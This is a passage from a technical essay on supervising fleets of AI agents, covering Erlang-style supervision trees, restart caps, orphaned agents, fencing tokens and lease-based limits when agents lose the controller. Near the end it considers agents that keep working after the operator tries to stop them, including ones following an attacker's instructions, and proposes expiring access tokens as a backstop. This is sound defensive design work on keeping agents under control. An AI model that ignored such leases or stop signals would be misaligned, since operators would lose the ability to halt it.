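Rejecting every late result is safe but can waste good work. By 14:39 the original worker may have almost finished its service, while the replacement has worked on it for less than nine minutes. If each has its own copy of the code, the sub-lead can test the late result. If it passes, the sub-lead gives the original worker a higher attempt number, accepts its version and stops the replacement.

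### Supervision trees in Erlang

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges in the 1980s, has a well-established method for deciding which process restarts another. An Erlang program consists of many small processes. Erlang's standard library, OTP, arranges them in a supervision tree, in which workers carry out the program's tasks and supervisors only start, monitor and restart the processes below them.

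Links tell supervisors about failures. When a process ends abnormally, the Erlang runtime sends an exit signal to every process linked to it. An ordinary process that receives the signal ends as well, so processes that depend on each other stop together. A supervisor turns the signal into a message and applies its restart strategy:

- **one_for_one** restarts only the process that ended.
- **one_for_all** stops and restarts all the processes under the supervisor.
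- **rest_for_one** restarts the process that ended and those that started after it.

One_for_one suits the eight workers under a sub-lead, because each has a separate service. If they all used a test database that one of them had corrupted, one_for_all would be better.

Each supervisor also has a restart limit, such as three restarts in 60 seconds. If its processes fail more often than that, the supervisor stops all of them and then itself. The supervisor above it then handles this failure under its own limit. A problem that restarts at one level cannot fix therefore moves up the tree until a restart at a higher level fixes it or the whole program stops.

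Agents need a modified version of Erlang's supervision scheme. On a single machine, the Erlang runtime detects with certainty that a process has ended. A link between machines also breaks when their connection times out, so a supervisor may replace a process that is still running. Erlang processes restart almost instantly from a known state, whereas a restarted agent loses whatever existed only in its context. When a sub-lead reaches its restart limit, it should report the problem to its lead and leave its healthy workers running.

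Because supervisors only supervise, they rarely crash. A manager agent also calls models and tools, which gives it more ways to fail, so the ordinary program that runs the manager should count failures and carry out restarts.

### Local recovery or intervention from the top

Under the rule described earlier, the lowest manager still running handles a failure. A sub-lead knows the task and what its worker has already tried, but it cannot recognize a problem that affects other branches. If the model provider goes down and all 512 workers crash, each sub-lead sees only eight failures. With a limit of three restarts per worker, the sub-leads would make 1,536 useless restarts. If the limit of three instead covered all the restarts under one sub-lead, as Erlang's limit does for a supervisor, they would make 192 before passing the problem up. The controller could then pause the migration until the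 provider recovers.

Attempt limits multiply when every level retries. If the controller, the lead and the sub-lead each allow three attempts, the agents will try 27 times (3 × 3 × 3) to migrate a service that none of them can migrate. An overall cap for each task prevents this. TeaParty's design allows three attempts per phase of a task and nine per agent in total. It retries after crashes and stalls, but not when an agent reports that it cannot do the work.

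The controller should therefore intervene when managers are silent, when a lead reaches its restart limit, or when several branches fail together. Its own automatic replacements still need the cap described earlier for mass silence. When the controller takes over a task, it should issue a new fencing token, because the silent manager may resume and try to recover the same task.

### Orphans

When the third lead crashes, its 72 agents can continue working, stop safely or wait for a new lead to adopt them. TeaParty's design, which is only a proposal, combines stopping with adoption. Each agent updates a heartbeat file every 30 seconds and checks its manager's file equally often. A file that is more than 120 seconds old counts as stale. The design assumes that all the agents share a local disk. Applied to the third lead, it would work as follows:

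| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:20:00 | The lead updates its file and crashes |
| 14:22:00 | The file becomes stale |
| By 14:22:30 | Each sub-lead notices, confirms that the lead's process is gone and begins to shut down |
| By 14:23:30 | Each sub-lead has had up to 60 seconds to finish, then saves its files and exits |
| By 14:26:00 | The workers notice that their sub-leads are gone |
| By 14:27:00 | The workers have saved their files and exited |

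A later agent can resume from the saved files and the earlier conversation. A ten-minute compilation will not finish in the 60 seconds, which TeaParty accepts because nobody is left to use the result.

A new lead could use it, however. In the same design, a restarted manager goes through its list of agents, merges finished work and restarts crashed agents. It adopts those still running by writing a fresh heartbeat file, so they detect a live manager again. But the level above the lead uses the same 120-second threshold, so it would begin recovery just as the sub-leads begin to shut down, and the design includes no way to cancel a shutdown. The new lead would probably find few sub-leads left to adopt. Orphans should wait longer before shutting down than a replacement normally takes. If the controller detects the crash in 25 seconds and needs two minutes to start a new lead, a wait of ten minutes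 leaves plenty of margin.

Adoption also needs a fencing token, a number that increases each time a new lead takes over. If the old lead was only slow, it may resume and send instructions to sub-leads that now have a new manager. The new lead should include its higher number in every instruction, and the sub-leads should ignore instructions with a lower one.

While they wait, orphans can continue with work that needs no decisions and changes only their own copies of the code. A sub-lead can let its eight workers finish and put their results in shared storage for the new lead. But this work should have a time limit, or the 72 agents might work all night on a migration that the operator has cancelled.

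### When agents lose the controller

An agent that cannot reach the controller cannot tell from that alone whether the controller or the status server has crashed or its own connection has failed.

Stopping at once can leave an operation half done. Suppose a worker has switched off the old version of a service and is about to start the new one. If it stops there, the service stays down until somebody notices, even though the change needed only another 30 seconds. Stopping at once would also let a failed status server halt the whole migration, as in the earlier comparison with Facebook's health checks.

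AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* recommends letting agents finish their current tasks during brief coordinator outages and reassigning tasks when heartbeats stop. Together, these can cause the double payment from the start of this section, because the agent keeps working while the coordinator reassigns its task. An operator who adopts both also needs fencing tokens and idempotency keys.

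Continuing indefinitely is risky too. The operator may be trying to stop the agent, perhaps because it is following an attacker's instructions. A reasonable compromise is to reduce what the agent may do as the silence continues:

| Time since the last lease renewal | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 60 seconds | Continue normally |
| 1 to 10 minutes | Work on its own copy, but make no payments, send no outside messages, deploy nothing and start no agents |
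| More than 10 minutes | Save its work and exit |

Before an agent begins an operation that it cannot safely leave half done, it should check that its lease will last long enough and request a longer one if it won't. The worker in the example would then already have permission to start the new version when it switched off the old one.

A faulty or compromised agent may ignore these rules, so the resources should also enforce a limit. The operator could make access tokens for the repository and the payment gateway expire after ten minutes unless renewed. If agents renew them every minute, an outage of less than nine minutes will not cut off any healthy agent, and an agent that ignores its lease will still lose access ten minutes after its last renewal.
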